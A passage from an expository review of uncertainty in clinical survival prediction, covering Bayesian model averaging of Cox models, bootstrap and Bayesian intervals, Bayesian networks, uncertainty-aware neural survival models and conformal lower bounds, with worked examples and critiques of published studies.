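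Suppose a researcher has three Cox models, with BICs of 1000, 1002 and 1006. Only the differences matter, so the calculation can start from the best model:

| Model | BIC | exp(−difference/2) | Weight | Patient's five-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| B | 1002 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| C | 1006 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

(The weights add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

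The averaged forecast is 0.75, whereas model A alone would have given this patient 0.80. The weighted standard deviation of the models' forecasts is about 0.08, which adds to the uncertainty within each model. If each forecast had a standard error of 0.05, the total would be the square root of 0.05² + 0.08², or about 0.09, which is nearly twice the uncertainty reported from model A alone.

Averaging makes the forecast somewhat harder to read. Each of the three models has fixed hazard ratios, but a weighted average of their survival curves generally does not. A researcher can instead average the models' coefficients, counting a missing variable's coefficient as zero. This gives a readable list that looks like an ordinary Cox model, but it usually contains more variables than any of the models behind it.

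### A liver trial and a stroke study

Raftery, Madigan and Volinsky tested Bayesian model averaging on data from a Mayo Clinic trial that ran from 1974 to 1984, in which 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, received either a drug or a placebo. Averaging improved the predictions in this and a second example by an amount they thought could matter clinically.

The tutorial *Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999) used the same trial, and *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) summarizes the results. Of the 304 patients with complete enough records, 123 died. The stepwise model had the highest posterior probability of any model, but only 17%. A model that two statisticians had chosen earlier by a more careful procedure had 5%.

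The probability that a variable belongs in the model is the sum of the probabilities of all the models that contain it. The table compares each variable's probability with its p-value from stepwise selection.

| Variable | P-value | Probability that it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin, albumin and age | below 0.001 | over 99% |
| Edema (swelling) | 0.007 | 84% |
| Prothrombin time (speed of clotting) | 0.006 | 78% |
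| Copper in the urine | 0.009 | 72% |
| Stage of the disease under the microscope | 0.09 | 34% |
| SGOT (a liver enzyme) | 0.08 | 22% |

A p-value of 0.009 is conventionally strong evidence, but model averaging leaves a 28% chance that copper does not belong in the model. The probabilities also distinguish indecisive data from evidence of no effect, which a high p-value cannot do. The data are indecisive about SGOT, which has a 22% probability of belonging in the model, but the trial drug's 2% is evidence that it makes no difference to survival.

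These probabilities can mislead when variables overlap. In an ordinary regression example about crime rates, Raftery, Painter and Volinsky included police spending in 1959 and in 1960 as separate variables. The two are so similar that the favored models contain only one of them, and their probabilities came out at 75% and 25%. Someone who read only the 25% figure might conclude that police spending hardly mattered.

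Hoeting and colleagues built the models on half of the liver patients and tested their predictions on the other half. They concluded that averaging predicted who was at risk 6% more effectively than the stepwise model. Averaging scored 217.1 and the stepwise model scored 220.7 (lower is better), and the 6% appears to be the improvement per death. The score is based on the Cox model's comparisons between patients, so it measures how well the models predict relative risk, not whether forecast probabilities such as 0.75 are calibrated.

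They also sorted the test patients into three risk groups. Of the patients whom averaging put in the highest-risk group, 81% died, against 75% for the stepwise model. Each method's highest-risk group included 43 patients who died, so the rates differ only because averaging put 10 survivors there and the stepwise model put 14. David Draper, a statistician who commented on the tutorial, calculated standard errors of 5 and 6 percentage points for the two death rates and called the result "hardly a rousing victory". He expected averaging to help less as the number of patients per variable grows.

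In *Bayesian Model Averaging in Proportional Hazard Models*, Volinsky, Madigan and colleagues (1997) applied the method to strokes in the Cardiovascular Health Study, a large American study of older people. Averaging again predicted better than the standard way of selecting a model, and it better identified people at high risk. The p-values again tended to make the evidence look stronger than it was. This is useful support from a second disease, but some of the researchers also analyzed the liver trial, and they introduced the score in the same paper.

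A different group, Augustin, Sauerbrei and Schumacher (2005), compared more alternatives in *The practical utility of incorporating model selection uncertainty into prognostic models*. They compared Bayesian averaging with a single selected model, a full model with every variable, and a second kind of averaging whose weights come from repeatedly resampling the patients. The two kinds of averaging gave similar results on two sets of survival data. The group found both especially useful when there are many candidate variables, some of which probably have no influence.

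Keeping all the variables is a more serious alternative to model averaging than it sounds. Draper questioned why researchers select variables at all, and showed with body fat data that a regression on all 13 measurements gave more reliable intervals than any standard selection method, though not better than those from averaging. The penalized Cox model that did well in the benchmarks described earlier also starts from all the variables, and outperforming it would be more impressive than outperforming stepwise selection.

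### What the weights depend on

The posterior probabilities depend on choices the researcher makes before fitting any model, so they are less objective than they look. In the invented example, the three models had equal priors. If the researcher had thought model B three times as plausible as each of the others, the weights would have been 0.46, 0.51 and 0.02, and the forecast would have been 0.72 instead of 0.75.

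Equal priors are not neutral either. Suppose the researcher adds a fourth model that differs from B only in using a nearly identical blood test, and that has the same BIC and forecast. The two versions of B now have a combined weight of 0.41, up from 0.26 for B alone, and the averaged forecast falls to 0.73, although the new model adds no information. To prevent this, E. I. George, another commentator on the tutorial, was developing priors that divide a fixed probability among similar models.

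The BIC also contains a hidden prior on the size of the variables' effects. In reply to the comments, Hoeting and colleagues acknowledged that critics find it too favorable to simple models. They saw this as an advantage, because a variable that gets a high probability despite that bias probably does have an effect.

*Bayesian Information Criterion for Censored Survival Models* proposes setting n in the BIC penalty to the number of deaths instead of the number of patients, because censored patients carry less information. In the liver trial, this would reduce n from 304 to 123. If one model had one more variable than another, its weight relative to the other would rise by a factor of about 1.6. The change improved predictions of stroke in the Cardiovascular Health Study.

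The choice of candidate models matters most in Bayesian model averaging. Raftery, Painter and Volinsky define a model's weight as the probability that it is correct, given that one of the models considered is correct. If every candidate is a Cox model without interactions, the average leaves out uncertainty about whether hazards are proportional or whether age matters more once a tumor has spread, and the candidates could all make the same wrong prediction.

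*Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking* (Clarke, 2003) compares Bayesian model averaging with stacking, which chooses the weights by testing the models on held-out data. When the correct model is among the candidates and the data are not too noisy, averaging is never worse than stacking and often better. The first condition is hard to meet in medicine, where nobody expects a short formula to be exactly right.

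The software searches efficiently for the best models, but the search slows down a lot beyond about 40 to 45 variables. By default, the program first cuts any list of more than 31 variables to 31 by backward stepwise elimination. A researcher with thousands of gene measurements would therefore begin with stepwise elimination, the procedure that averaging was meant to replace, and the final probabilities would not include the uncertainty from that step.

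### How much a forecast depends on who was in the study

Even if researchers knew the right variables, a different group of patients would have given them different weights. Hageman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating uncertainty when providing individual cardiovascular risk predictions*, measured this for 8,355 people in Utrecht who already had cardiovascular disease and whom researchers had followed for a median of 8.2 years. Their model predicts the risk of another cardiovascular event within ten years. It is a Weibull model, in which the hazard can rise, fall or stay constant over time according to a simple formula:

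H(t) = (t/b)ᵃ

Here b sets the time scale, and the hazard rises over time if a is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. A Bayesian fit gives many plausible sets of values for the model's parameters. Calculating the patient's risk with each set gives a range of risks, and the middle 95% of them form the credible interval.

The Bayesian model's forecasts were very similar to those of an ordinary Weibull model, so adding intervals did not make the model harder to read or, presumably, less accurate. The median interval was 5.3 percentage points wide (for example, from 18% to 23.3%), and 17% of the patients had intervals at least 10 points wide. Hageman and colleagues also combined the forecasts with hazard ratios from drug trials, including the uncertainty in those ratios, to estimate the probability that a treatment would lower a patient's risk by a worthwhile amount.

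Bootstrapping produces similar intervals without Bayesian statistics. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original patients, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then rebuilds the model from scratch and predicts the same patient's risk. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the predictions form the interval. If rebuilding the model includes selecting variables, the interval also reflects the uncertainty in that step.

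Riley and colleagues used this method to show how much the size of the study matters. They built two logistic regression models, which do not use survival times, to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. One used 40,830 patients and the other a random 500 of them, only 35 of whom had died. For one patient, the second model's estimated risk was 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. The interval shows that the patient's risk could be fairly low or very high, which a doctor could not tell from the 0.24 alone.

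Intervals can also differ systematically between groups of patients. Riley and colleagues describe a Bayesian logistic regression model that predicts whether cancer patients will need acute care after starting chemotherapy. Its predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for any other ethnic group.

### What these intervals leave out

Hageman and colleagues warn that their intervals reflect only sampling error, not bias in the predictions. If the clinic's patients were healthier than those at another hospital, every risk forecast could be too low at that hospital, and the intervals would be just as narrow.

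Riley and colleagues describe a test of a breast cancer recurrence model on new patients. The model predicted a five-year risk of 0.2 for one group, but the interval for that group's actual risk was about 0.25 to 0.45, which excludes the prediction. This check requires outcome data from the new patients, and it describes everyone with the same predicted risk rather than one person with particular characteristics.

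In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) show how much can depend on modeling decisions even when sampling error is tiny. They used the records of 3.8 million patients in England to build several Cox models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The first used the same variables as QRISK2, which British family doctors used to decide who should be offered a statin. The others added more variables, the calendar year and the region, and the last comparison also changed how they filled in missing data.

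The models performed almost identically on the usual measure, with C-indexes from 0.86 to 0.87. But for women whose risk in the first model was between 9% and 10%, just below the 10% treatment threshold, the final model's estimates mostly ranged from 4.4% to 16.3%. Pate and colleagues estimate that the choice of model could change whether 3.8 million people qualify for a statin.

The calendar year made the biggest difference. The hazard of cardiovascular disease had been falling by about 4% a year, or about a third over a decade, so a model that omits this trend overestimates the risk of patients seen recently.

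Bayesian model averaging would probably not have revealed the spread, although it seems well suited to the problem. In a dataset this large, tiny differences in fit add up. Across two million patients, a log-likelihood advantage of only 0.00001 per patient comes to 20. The penalty for one extra variable subtracts about 7, which still leaves the larger model with more than 99.99% of the weight. The average would then be practically the same as that one model, with a very narrow interval. That is reasonable if the model is right, but Pate and colleagues could not include diet or physical activity, which the records lacked, and adding them might have changed individual risks again.

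### A risk of 0.051 and a threshold of 0.05

Accounting for uncertainty can also change the forecast itself. In the prostate biopsy example, which uses a logistic regression for diagnosis rather than a survival model, a man's estimated cancer risk was 0.051, just above his threshold of 0.05. When Riley and colleagues bootstrapped the model, his possible risks formed a lopsided distribution with a median of 0.043 and a mean of 0.047. They recommend using the mean, because it takes the uncertainty in the equation into account, and this puts his estimated risk just below the threshold.

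Statisticians also use the bootstrap to correct bias, which in this example would lead to the opposite recommendation. The resampled models' risk estimates averaged 0.004 below the original estimate. A researcher who took this as a sign that the method tends to underestimate the man's risk would add 0.004 to the original estimate, get 0.055 and recommend the biopsy.

The disagreement matters little in this case. A threshold of 0.05 means that the man has no preference between having the biopsy and not having it at that risk, so the wrong choice at 0.047 or 0.055 would do him little harm on average. The width of the distribution may be more useful to his doctor than its mean, since a wide distribution is a reason to look for more information, such as another test. Riley and colleagues do not recommend showing the interval to every patient.

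### Forecasting the end of a study from its beginning

Unlike an average of Cox models, a Bayesian network starts with the overall probability of the event and adjusts it for each fact about the patient. Suppose 10% of patients relapse within a year, and a certain marker is present in 60% of those who relapse and 20% of those who do not. The marker is three times as common among patients who relapse, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3. By Bayes' theorem, a patient with the marker has odds of relapse of 3 × (10/90), or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

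The simplest version of the method multiplies the ratios for all the variables as if they were independent. If a patient had both jaundice and high bilirubin, which causes jaundice, it would count the same evidence twice. A Bayesian network avoids this by letting variables depend on one another, with arrows in a graph showing the dependencies. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

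*A Bayesian Perspective on Early Stage Event Prediction in Longitudinal Data* (Fard, Wang and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for forecasting who will have had the event by the end of a study from its early data. A computer search finds a network that fits the early data, and this network supplies the likelihoods. An accelerated failure time model, a type of survival model that describes event times with a formula such as the Weibull, then projects the share of the whole group that will have had the event by a later date. This projection replaces the early prior.

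Suppose the formula in the example projects that 25% of patients will relapse within three years. The marker still has a ratio of 3, so the patient's odds are 3 × (25/75), or 1 to 1, and the three-year risk is 50%, a calculation the doctor can follow at every step.

The result depends heavily on the projection, though. A Weibull curve that passes through 10% at one year reaches 25% at three years if a is about 0.91. If a is 1.3, it reaches 36%, and the patient's risk becomes 62%. One year of data with few events might not be enough to tell these two curves apart, and the method gives no interval to show this uncertainty.

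Fard and colleagues trained the models on the data available when half of the events had happened and tested them on outcomes at the end of the study. The table shows the results for their five medical datasets. Accuracy is the share of patients the model classified correctly. AUC is the share of pairs of one patient with the event and one without that the model ranked in the right order.

| Dataset | Patients | Accuracy: Cox model | Accuracy: Fard's network | AUC: Cox model | AUC: ordinary Bayesian network | AUC: Fard's network |
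|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 673 | 0.632 | 0.754 | 0.619 | 0.635 | 0.673 |
| Colon cancer | 888 | 0.490 | 0.622 | 0.610 | 0.633 | 0.659 |
| Primary biliary cirrhosis | 276 | 0.657 | 0.748 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 0.786 |
| Framingham heart study | 5,209 | 0.745 | 0.892 | 0.863 | 0.959 | 0.979 |
| Heart failure readmission | 4,417 | 0.651 | 0.815 | 0.612 | 0.651 | 0.667 |

On average, the new method was 13 percentage points more accurate than the Cox model. Its AUC was about 7 points higher than the Cox model's and 3 points higher than that of an ordinary Bayesian network.

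The gain in accuracy partly reflects an uneven comparison. A model trained on an early period will predict too few events by the end of the study unless somebody adjusts it for the longer follow-up, and the projection makes that adjustment by raising everyone's predicted risk. Fard and colleagues argue that survival models cannot forecast beyond the period they have observed. That is a fair criticism of the Cox model, whose baseline has no formula to extend, but a Weibull model that includes the patients' variables can forecast further. The comparison included neither such a model nor a neural network. Fard and colleagues also tried two formulas for the projection and reported whichever did better.

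Changing the prior cannot explain the gain in AUC over the ordinary network, because it multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. This leaves the patients' order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The gain must come from some other difference between the two methods, perhaps in how they treat censored patients.

That treatment is crude. For each patient who drops out, the method compares the share of patients who would have had the event by that time with the share who would have been censored. If the first share is larger, it labels the patient as having had the event. If the shares at three years were 30% and 20%, for example, everyone who dropped out then would be labeled as having had the event, whatever their characteristics, even though all of them were event-free when last seen.

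The method also assumes that the likelihoods stay the same over time. This fixes the ratio between two patients' odds, much as the Cox model fixes the ratio between their hazards. A marker that predicts early relapses but not late ones would keep its ratio of 3 in the three-year forecast, where it no longer applies.

### What a clinician can read from the graph

In *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Agard, Roman and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for the readability of Bayesian networks. They openly advocate the method, and they write about predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, rather than about survival models. A doctor can see from the graph which variables are directly linked to the outcome and look up in a table how common fever is among patients with sepsis.

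The network also works with whatever results are available. In one example, a patient has a fever and a high lactate level, but the white cell count and other tests are not back yet. The network gives a probability of sepsis from the first two findings and updates it when a new result arrives. A standard Cox model needs a value for every variable, so someone has to fill in any missing ones first.

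Agard and colleagues compare this to the way doctors reason, which is fair for a small graph, but the tables grow quickly. A variable with five yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs a table with 32 rows, and one with five three-level variables needs 243. Most networks also sort measurements into categories. This suits doctors who think in cutoffs, such as a lactate level above 2, but a cutoff there treats a patient at 2.1 the same as one at 8.

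The arrows in a Bayesian network learned from data show only which variables are statistically related, and the same data can often support an arrow in either direction. A doctor could easily misread an arrow from a drug to death as meaning that the drug causes death, a mistake they could also make with the chemotherapy term in SurvKAN's equation.

Despite its name, a Bayesian network also does not always give the uncertainty in its estimates. If a row of the table is based on ten patients, three of whom died, the network may use only the 30% figure, although a 95% interval would run from about 7% to 65%. Fard and colleagues use single estimates like this. They also keep only the best-scoring graph, using half the BIC as the score. Stepwise selection also has this fault of keeping a single model, and averaging over several graphs would in principle fix it. The allergy network described earlier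 did give intervals, which were wider for rare combinations of test results.

### Replacing the network or keeping it

An average of Cox models or a Bayesian network is an alternative to a hospital's existing deep survival model, but neither would explain why that model forecasts 0.51 for a patient. If a doctor compared the two models' forecasts and they differed, the readable model's reasons would explain only its own forecast.

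Replacing a deep survival model with a readable one makes sense where the readable model predicts about as well, which the benchmarks suggest is common for tables with a few thousand patients or fewer. In those cases, a Bayesian Weibull model like the one from Utrecht has a readable structure and provides an uncertainty interval for each patient. Replacement is less attractive for scans and long health records, where deep models are most likely to predict better.

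Unlike the other methods, the bootstrap works with any model, including a deep survival model. It would require training the network perhaps a thousand times and keeping every copy, because each new patient's interval comes from running all of them. The doctor would learn how much the forecast depends on which patients were in the training data, but each network would still be opaque. Bayesian neural networks aim to provide similar information with less computation by giving a single network's weights a range of plausible values.

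## Neural survival models that report their own uncertainty, and tests of their coverage

Researchers can add an error range to a deep survival model's forecasts in three main ways. They can run many plausible versions of the network and measure how much the forecasts differ. They can build a network that outputs its own uncertainty. Or they can leave the network unchanged and correct its forecasts using the outcomes of patients outside the training data.

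The uncertainty ranges that neural survival models report are useful only if their coverage matches the stated level and they are narrow enough to help with a decision. They should also widen for patients unlike those in the training data.

### Many versions of one network

A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a range of plausible values, usually described by a bell curve. To make a forecast, the software draws one value for every weight, runs the patient's data through the resulting network, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. If five draws give five-year survival probabilities of 0.42, 0.47, 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60, the forecast is their average, 0.51. The spread of these probabilities reflects the epistemic uncertainty, much as the spread between Cox models does in Bayesian model averaging.

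Researchers can't calculate the exact probability distributions of the weights in a network of useful size. They usually approximate them by variational inference, which searches for the closest bell curves. Each weight then needs two numbers, a mean and a spread, instead of one. In a small network described in *Efficient Training of Probabilistic Neural Networks for Survival Analysis* (Lillelund, Magris and Pedersen, 2024), this raised the number of parameters from 2,849 to 5,700.

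Dropout takes less computation. If developers keep switching off random nodes after training, the same patient gets a slightly different forecast on each run. *WTNN* (2025) uses this method in a network based on the Weibull formula to put a spread around each patient's survival probabilities. An ensemble is a set of networks with different random starting weights. It resembles the bootstrap, but if every network learns from the same patients, it shows only how much a forecast depends on chance in the training, without the effect of who was in the study.

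The spread between versions leaves out aleatory uncertainty, the variation between similar patients, so it is not a range for the patient's survival time. *CausalDeepCENT* (2022) draws a similar distinction, then builds its intervals for survival times from repeated dropout runs. The intervals will be too narrow unless those runs also include this variation.

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but the spread of predictions from dropout does not. Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues (2019) chose Bayesian weights in *Bayesian Modelling in Practice* partly for this reason, and partly because developers using dropout have to tune the share of nodes they switch off.

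### Tests of Bayesian weights and dropout

Lillelund and colleagues compared a plain network like DeepSurv with three versions that estimate uncertainty. One had Bayesian weights and one used dropout. The third, SNGP, replaced the last layer with a Gaussian process, which gives a variance along with each prediction. They used four datasets, ranging from 1,902 breast cancer patients to 38,520 patients in intensive care.

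The versions with Bayesian weights and with dropout failed the D-calibration test on the two largest datasets. Lillelund and colleagues emphasize that SNGP passed on all four datasets, but so did an ordinary Cox model and the plain network, the latter only narrowly on the intensive care data. On that dataset, adding Bayesian weights made the forecasts less reliable, raising the average difference between predicted and observed probabilities from 2.6 percentage points to 9.6.

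The tuning may be part of the cause, as it was in the benchmark by Dening and colleagues. Lillelund and colleagues chose the settings with the best C-index, and they note that their training objective rewards good ranking and not calibration.

Bayesian weights and dropout passed a separate test of their credible intervals on every dataset. But on one dataset of 4,024 cancer patients, six different models got p-values between 0.486 and 0.489, which suggests that the test barely distinguishes between them. SNGP, the best calibrated of the three additions, cannot produce a credible interval for an individual patient.

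In *NeuralSurv* (2025), Monod, Micheli and Bhatt present a more elaborate Bayesian network designed for small datasets. The model starts with a Weibull hazard curve, which the network scales for each patient and time. In the standard version, the scaling factor is between 0 and 2. With little data, the forecasts stay close to the smooth Weibull curve. Monod and colleagues call this the first deep survival model with Bayesian uncertainty estimates, but Loya, Poduval and colleagues had published one in *Uncertainty Estimation in Cancer Survival Prediction* (2020).

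Monod and colleagues tested NeuralSurv on eight datasets, each cut down to 125 patients, with 100 for training and 25 for testing. It had a better integrated Brier score than ten other deep survival models on seven of the eight. On the METABRIC breast cancer records, it scored 0.212, against 0.243 for DeepHit and 0.289 for DeepSurv. These networks had far less data than they usually need, and a Cox model would be a more natural baseline at that size. Monod and colleagues acknowledge that traditional models often do well with so few patients, but leave those models out of the main comparison.

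The Brier score does not account for the interval around a forecast, so these results do not test the intervals. With simulated patients, the 90% credible intervals narrowed as the training set grew from 25 to 150 people. Monod and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, but an interval can also narrow around the wrong curve. They acknowledge that their approximations may miss other plausible sets of weights or make the model more or less certain than it should be.

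### A forecast from prototypes

Huang and colleagues avoid repeated runs by building the uncertainty into the network's output. Their evidential model contains a number of prototypes, which are artificial patients whose characteristics the network learns during training. Each prototype has a simple linear formula for the logarithm of survival time, a variance and a precision. For a new patient, the network first measures the similarity to each prototype:

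similarity = exp(−γ² × distance²)

This is 1 for an identical patient and approaches 0 with distance, at a speed set by γ. Multiplying the similarity by the prototype's precision gives the prototype's weight, w. The network then combines the prototypes' answers:

likely log-time = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

precision = w₁ + w₂ + …

Here each m is the log-time from one prototype's formula. The combined variance represents aleatory uncertainty, and low combined precision indicates high epistemic uncertainty.

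Suppose two prototypes have weights of 4 and 1 and give survival times of 24 and 60 months. The logarithms of these times are 3.18 and 4.09, and their weighted average is 3.36, or about 29 months. The precision is 5. If each prototype has a variance of 0.25, the combined variance is (4² × 0.25 + 1² × 0.25) / 5², or 0.17.

The model turns these numbers into two survival curves. The lower curve, called belief, counts only evidence that clearly supports survival beyond a given time. The upper curve, called plausibility, counts everything compatible with survival beyond that time. The table shows the two values at 24 months for three invented patients, each 100 times less similar to the prototypes than the one before. The prototypes' times are the same in every row.

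| Weights | Likely time | Variance | Precision | Survival at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 100 | 29 months | 0.17 | 500 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| 4 and 1 | 29 months | 0.17 | 5 | 0.23 to 0.93 |
| 0.04 and 0.01 | 29 months | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

A doctor who saw only the likely time would treat these patients alike. The range for the third patient shows that the model has almost no information to base its forecast on, which a plain DeepSurv forecast would not show.

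The combined variance is harder to defend. Both prototypes had a variance of 0.25, yet they combine to 0.17 because the formula treats them as independent pieces of evidence. If aleatory uncertainty is the variation between similar patients, it should not fall just because two prototypes contributed. Training may compensate by making the individual variances larger.

The prototypes do not make the model readable in practice. Huang and colleagues used 40, which means 880 learned numbers for the nine variables in METABRIC, compared with nine weights in a Cox model.

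### Results on patient records

Huang and colleagues compared their model with a Cox model and six machine learning methods on four datasets. "Best rival" in the table is the best score among the other models.

| Dataset | C-index: Cox | C-index: best rival | C-index: evidential | Brier: Cox | Brier: best rival | Brier: evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.172 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
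| GBSG (breast cancer) | 0.662 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.178 |
| SUPPORT (seriously ill patients) | 0.568 | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.204 | 0.192 | 0.196 |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.845 | 0.193 | 0.184 | 0.190 |

The evidential model ranked patients clearly better than the Cox model on SUPPORT and MIMIC-IV. It never led the best competing model by more than 0.006, about the size of the reported errors. On SUPPORT, four other models, including DeepSurv and a random survival forest, had better Brier scores.

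The MIMIC-IV scores need particular caution because the standard weighting behind the Brier score assumes that censoring is unrelated to prognosis. Huang and colleagues counted patients as censored when they left the hospital, which happened to 89% of them. Doctors discharge patients who are getting better, so censoring in this dataset is closely related to prognosis.

The tables list the Brier score under "Uncertainty", but neither it nor the C-index tests the intervals. Huang and colleagues checked the intervals' coverage only on simulated data. In one simulation with 2,000 records, coverage matched the stated levels well when no records were censored. With 50% censoring, the model slightly overestimated survival times and was less precise. Its intervals were wider than necessary, and the 90% and 99% intervals still contained most of the true times.

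This is a reasonable response to missing information, but Huang and colleagues set a lenient standard for calibration. They call the intervals calibrated if coverage is at least the stated level, so a 90% interval that contains 99% of the outcomes passes. In their hardest simulation, where hazards were not proportional, the lower and upper survival curves were very far apart. A range that wide might reflect the uncertainty correctly but be useless to a doctor. No clinicians took part in the study, so it did not test whether doctors would understand a belief curve or trust the model more because of it.

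*DPsurv* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to microscope slides of tumors. Its network sorts the tissue into types, such as dense tumor or dead tissue, and compares each type with its own prototypes. Two pathologists labeled the tissue types without seeing the network's assignments, and their labels agreed well with the network's. This makes the evidential model somewhat easier to inspect than most slide models, although an opaque network still turns the image into numbers first.

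Across five cancers, DPsurv had an average C-index of 0.704, the best of ten models. The earlier evidential model came last, with 0.598. Xing and colleagues say its good results on tabular data did not carry over to slides because it was not designed for such complex inputs.

The DPsurv paper describes the model's forecasts as well calibrated, but its average integrated Brier score was 0.310. A model that forecast a 50% chance of survival for everyone at all times would score about 0.25. The other nine models did worse, scoring 0.538 or above. In a separate experiment with fixed settings, DPsurv scored 0.209, so the quality of its probabilities seems to depend heavily on the settings.

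Xing and colleagues checked interval coverage on real patients. Intervals that used only the variance tended to be too narrow, while the coverage of intervals that used the precision was closer to the stated levels. But the check could include only patients who died during follow-up. These patients have shorter survival times than the rest, so coverage across all patients could be quite different.

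### Priors and tuning settings

Huang and colleagues say their approach avoids what they consider a fundamental limitation of Bayesian methods, the need for prior knowledge about a model's parameters. Their concern applies to NeuralSurv, whose prior for every network weight is a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. This is a convenient default rather than medical knowledge, since no doctor could say what a weight in the second layer should be. With only 100 patients, the prior could noticeably affect both the forecast and the interval.

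The evidential model also depends on choices that do not come from the data. Huang and colleagues fixed the number of prototypes at 40 and assumed that the logarithm of survival time follows a bell curve. They also set a parameter that controls how vague the forecasts can be by balancing a reward for belief against a reward for plausibility during training. A completely vague forecast is compatible with any outcome, so it gets full plausibility but no belief, and a low setting therefore allows vaguer forecasts. They report that heavier censoring calls for a higher setting, but they used 0.1 for all four patient datasets, in which censoring ranged from 32% to 89%.

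The similarity formula also contains an assumption about how quickly precision falls for unfamiliar patients. If a patient is at distance 3 from the only relevant prototype, and that prototype has a precision of 5, the patient's precision is 0.53 when γ is 0.5 and 0.0006 when γ is 1. The network learns γ from the training data, which contain few or no patients that far away.

Huang and colleagues have therefore replaced one set of assumptions with another. An advantage of the Bayesian prior, as Lillelund and colleagues note, is that its influence fades as the data grow. The cautiousness setting affects how the model learns from every patient, so there is no obvious reason for its influence to fade. The best way to compare the two approaches would be to vary the priors and the settings and measure coverage on the same patients.

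### A lower bound corrected on other patients

A network can also output a range of survival times directly. The network in *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) predicts five points on each patient's distribution of survival times, including the times by which the patient has a 10% and a 90% chance of having died. The resulting 80% intervals are much wider for some patients than for others. But the intervals could be too narrow, and conformal prediction can correct for this.

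In survival analysis, conformal methods usually produce a lower bound, which *Isotonic Survival Regression* (2026) defines as a time that a patient should outlive with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. These methods work with any model, however opaque. They need a calibration set of patients kept out of the training data.

Suppose there are 19 calibration patients, all with known survival times. For each one, the network estimates the time by which the patient has a 10% chance of dying. The developers subtract the patient's actual survival time from this estimate to get the overshoot. If the estimate was 15 months and the patient died at 12, the overshoot is 3 months. It is negative for a patient who outlived the estimate. The developers rank the 19 overshoots and take the second largest, say 4 months. They then subtract 4 months from every new patient's estimate, so an estimate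 of 15 months becomes a lower bound of 11.

This works because a new patient who resembles the calibration patients is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance of landing in one of the top two places, with an overshoot of more than 4 months, is 2 in 20, so the bound holds 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the network predicts poorly, but the correction is then larger and the bounds are shorter and less useful.

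With few calibration patients, rounding makes the bounds more conservative than intended. *Deep Kernel Survival Analysis and Subject-Specific Survival Time Prediction Intervals* (2020) found coverage above its 80% target with very little calibration data and close to 80% with more.

### When the calibration patients are censored

The calculation above needs survival times, which are often unknown. If the network first guesses 15 months and the patient was last seen alive at 8 months, nobody can tell whether the guess was too long. The simplest solution is to treat the last visit as the date of death. This is safe, because patients live at least that long, but it makes the overshoots look larger than they are, so the bounds are shorter than necessary.

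A method by Matteo Sesia and Vladimir Svetnik sets a cutoff, say 24 months, and keeps only the calibration patients whose follow-up would have lasted at least that long. It excludes someone last seen alive at 8 months. If someone died at 8 months, nobody knows how long their follow-up would have lasted, so the method draws a plausible length from a statistical model of censoring and keeps the patient if that length is at least 24 months. It then weights the remaining patients to represent those it excluded. No bound can exceed the cutoff.

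The guarantee is now weaker because it holds only approximately, as the data grow, and only if either the censoring model or the network's initial estimate is accurate. If sicker patients leave a study early and the censoring model ignores this, the calibration patients who remain will be healthier than average, and the bounds may be too long.

*History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) studies a related method that updates the prediction for patients who are still alive at a later visit. It proves that coverage falls below the target by at most the sum of two terms. One comes from errors in the censoring model. The other shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration patients, so halving it takes four times as many patients. Both terms are larger when few patients survive to the later visit.

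### How long and how accurate the bounds are

Hong (2026), in *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds*, tested the Sesia–Svetnik method on neural networks that predict survival from tumor slides. The table gives the estimated coverage (the target is 90%) and the typical bound in days for five cancers. The last column is for DPsurv's own bounds, without conformal correction.

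| Cancer | Last visit treated as death | Corrected for censoring | DPsurv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney (clear cell) | 94.9%, 135 days | 91.3%, 313 days | 95.5%, 215 days |
| Kidney (papillary) | 99.5%, 54 days | 98.5%, 253 days | 97.9%, 270 days |
| Lung | 94.4%, 39 days | 92.2%, 109 days | 94.8%, 174 days |
| Stomach | 95.9%, 43 days | 93.3%, 89 days | 94.5%, 97 days |
| Uterus | 98.4%, 140 days | 98.2%, 286 days | 100.1%, 270 days |

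(Coverage can exceed 100% because the estimate gives extra weight to some patients to allow for censoring.)

Correcting for censoring at least roughly doubled the typical bound, while coverage stayed above 90%. A separate analysis that averaged the gain over all patients was less favorable. The average gain was 174 days for clear cell kidney cancer but only 7 days for lung cancer. For lung cancer, the interval ran from a loss of 24 days to a gain of 35.

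DPsurv did surprisingly well without a coverage guarantee. For lung and stomach cancer, it had higher coverage and longer bounds than the conformal method. The two methods also used different networks, so DPsurv may have done better because it learned more from the slides. A developer could also apply the conformal correction to DPsurv.

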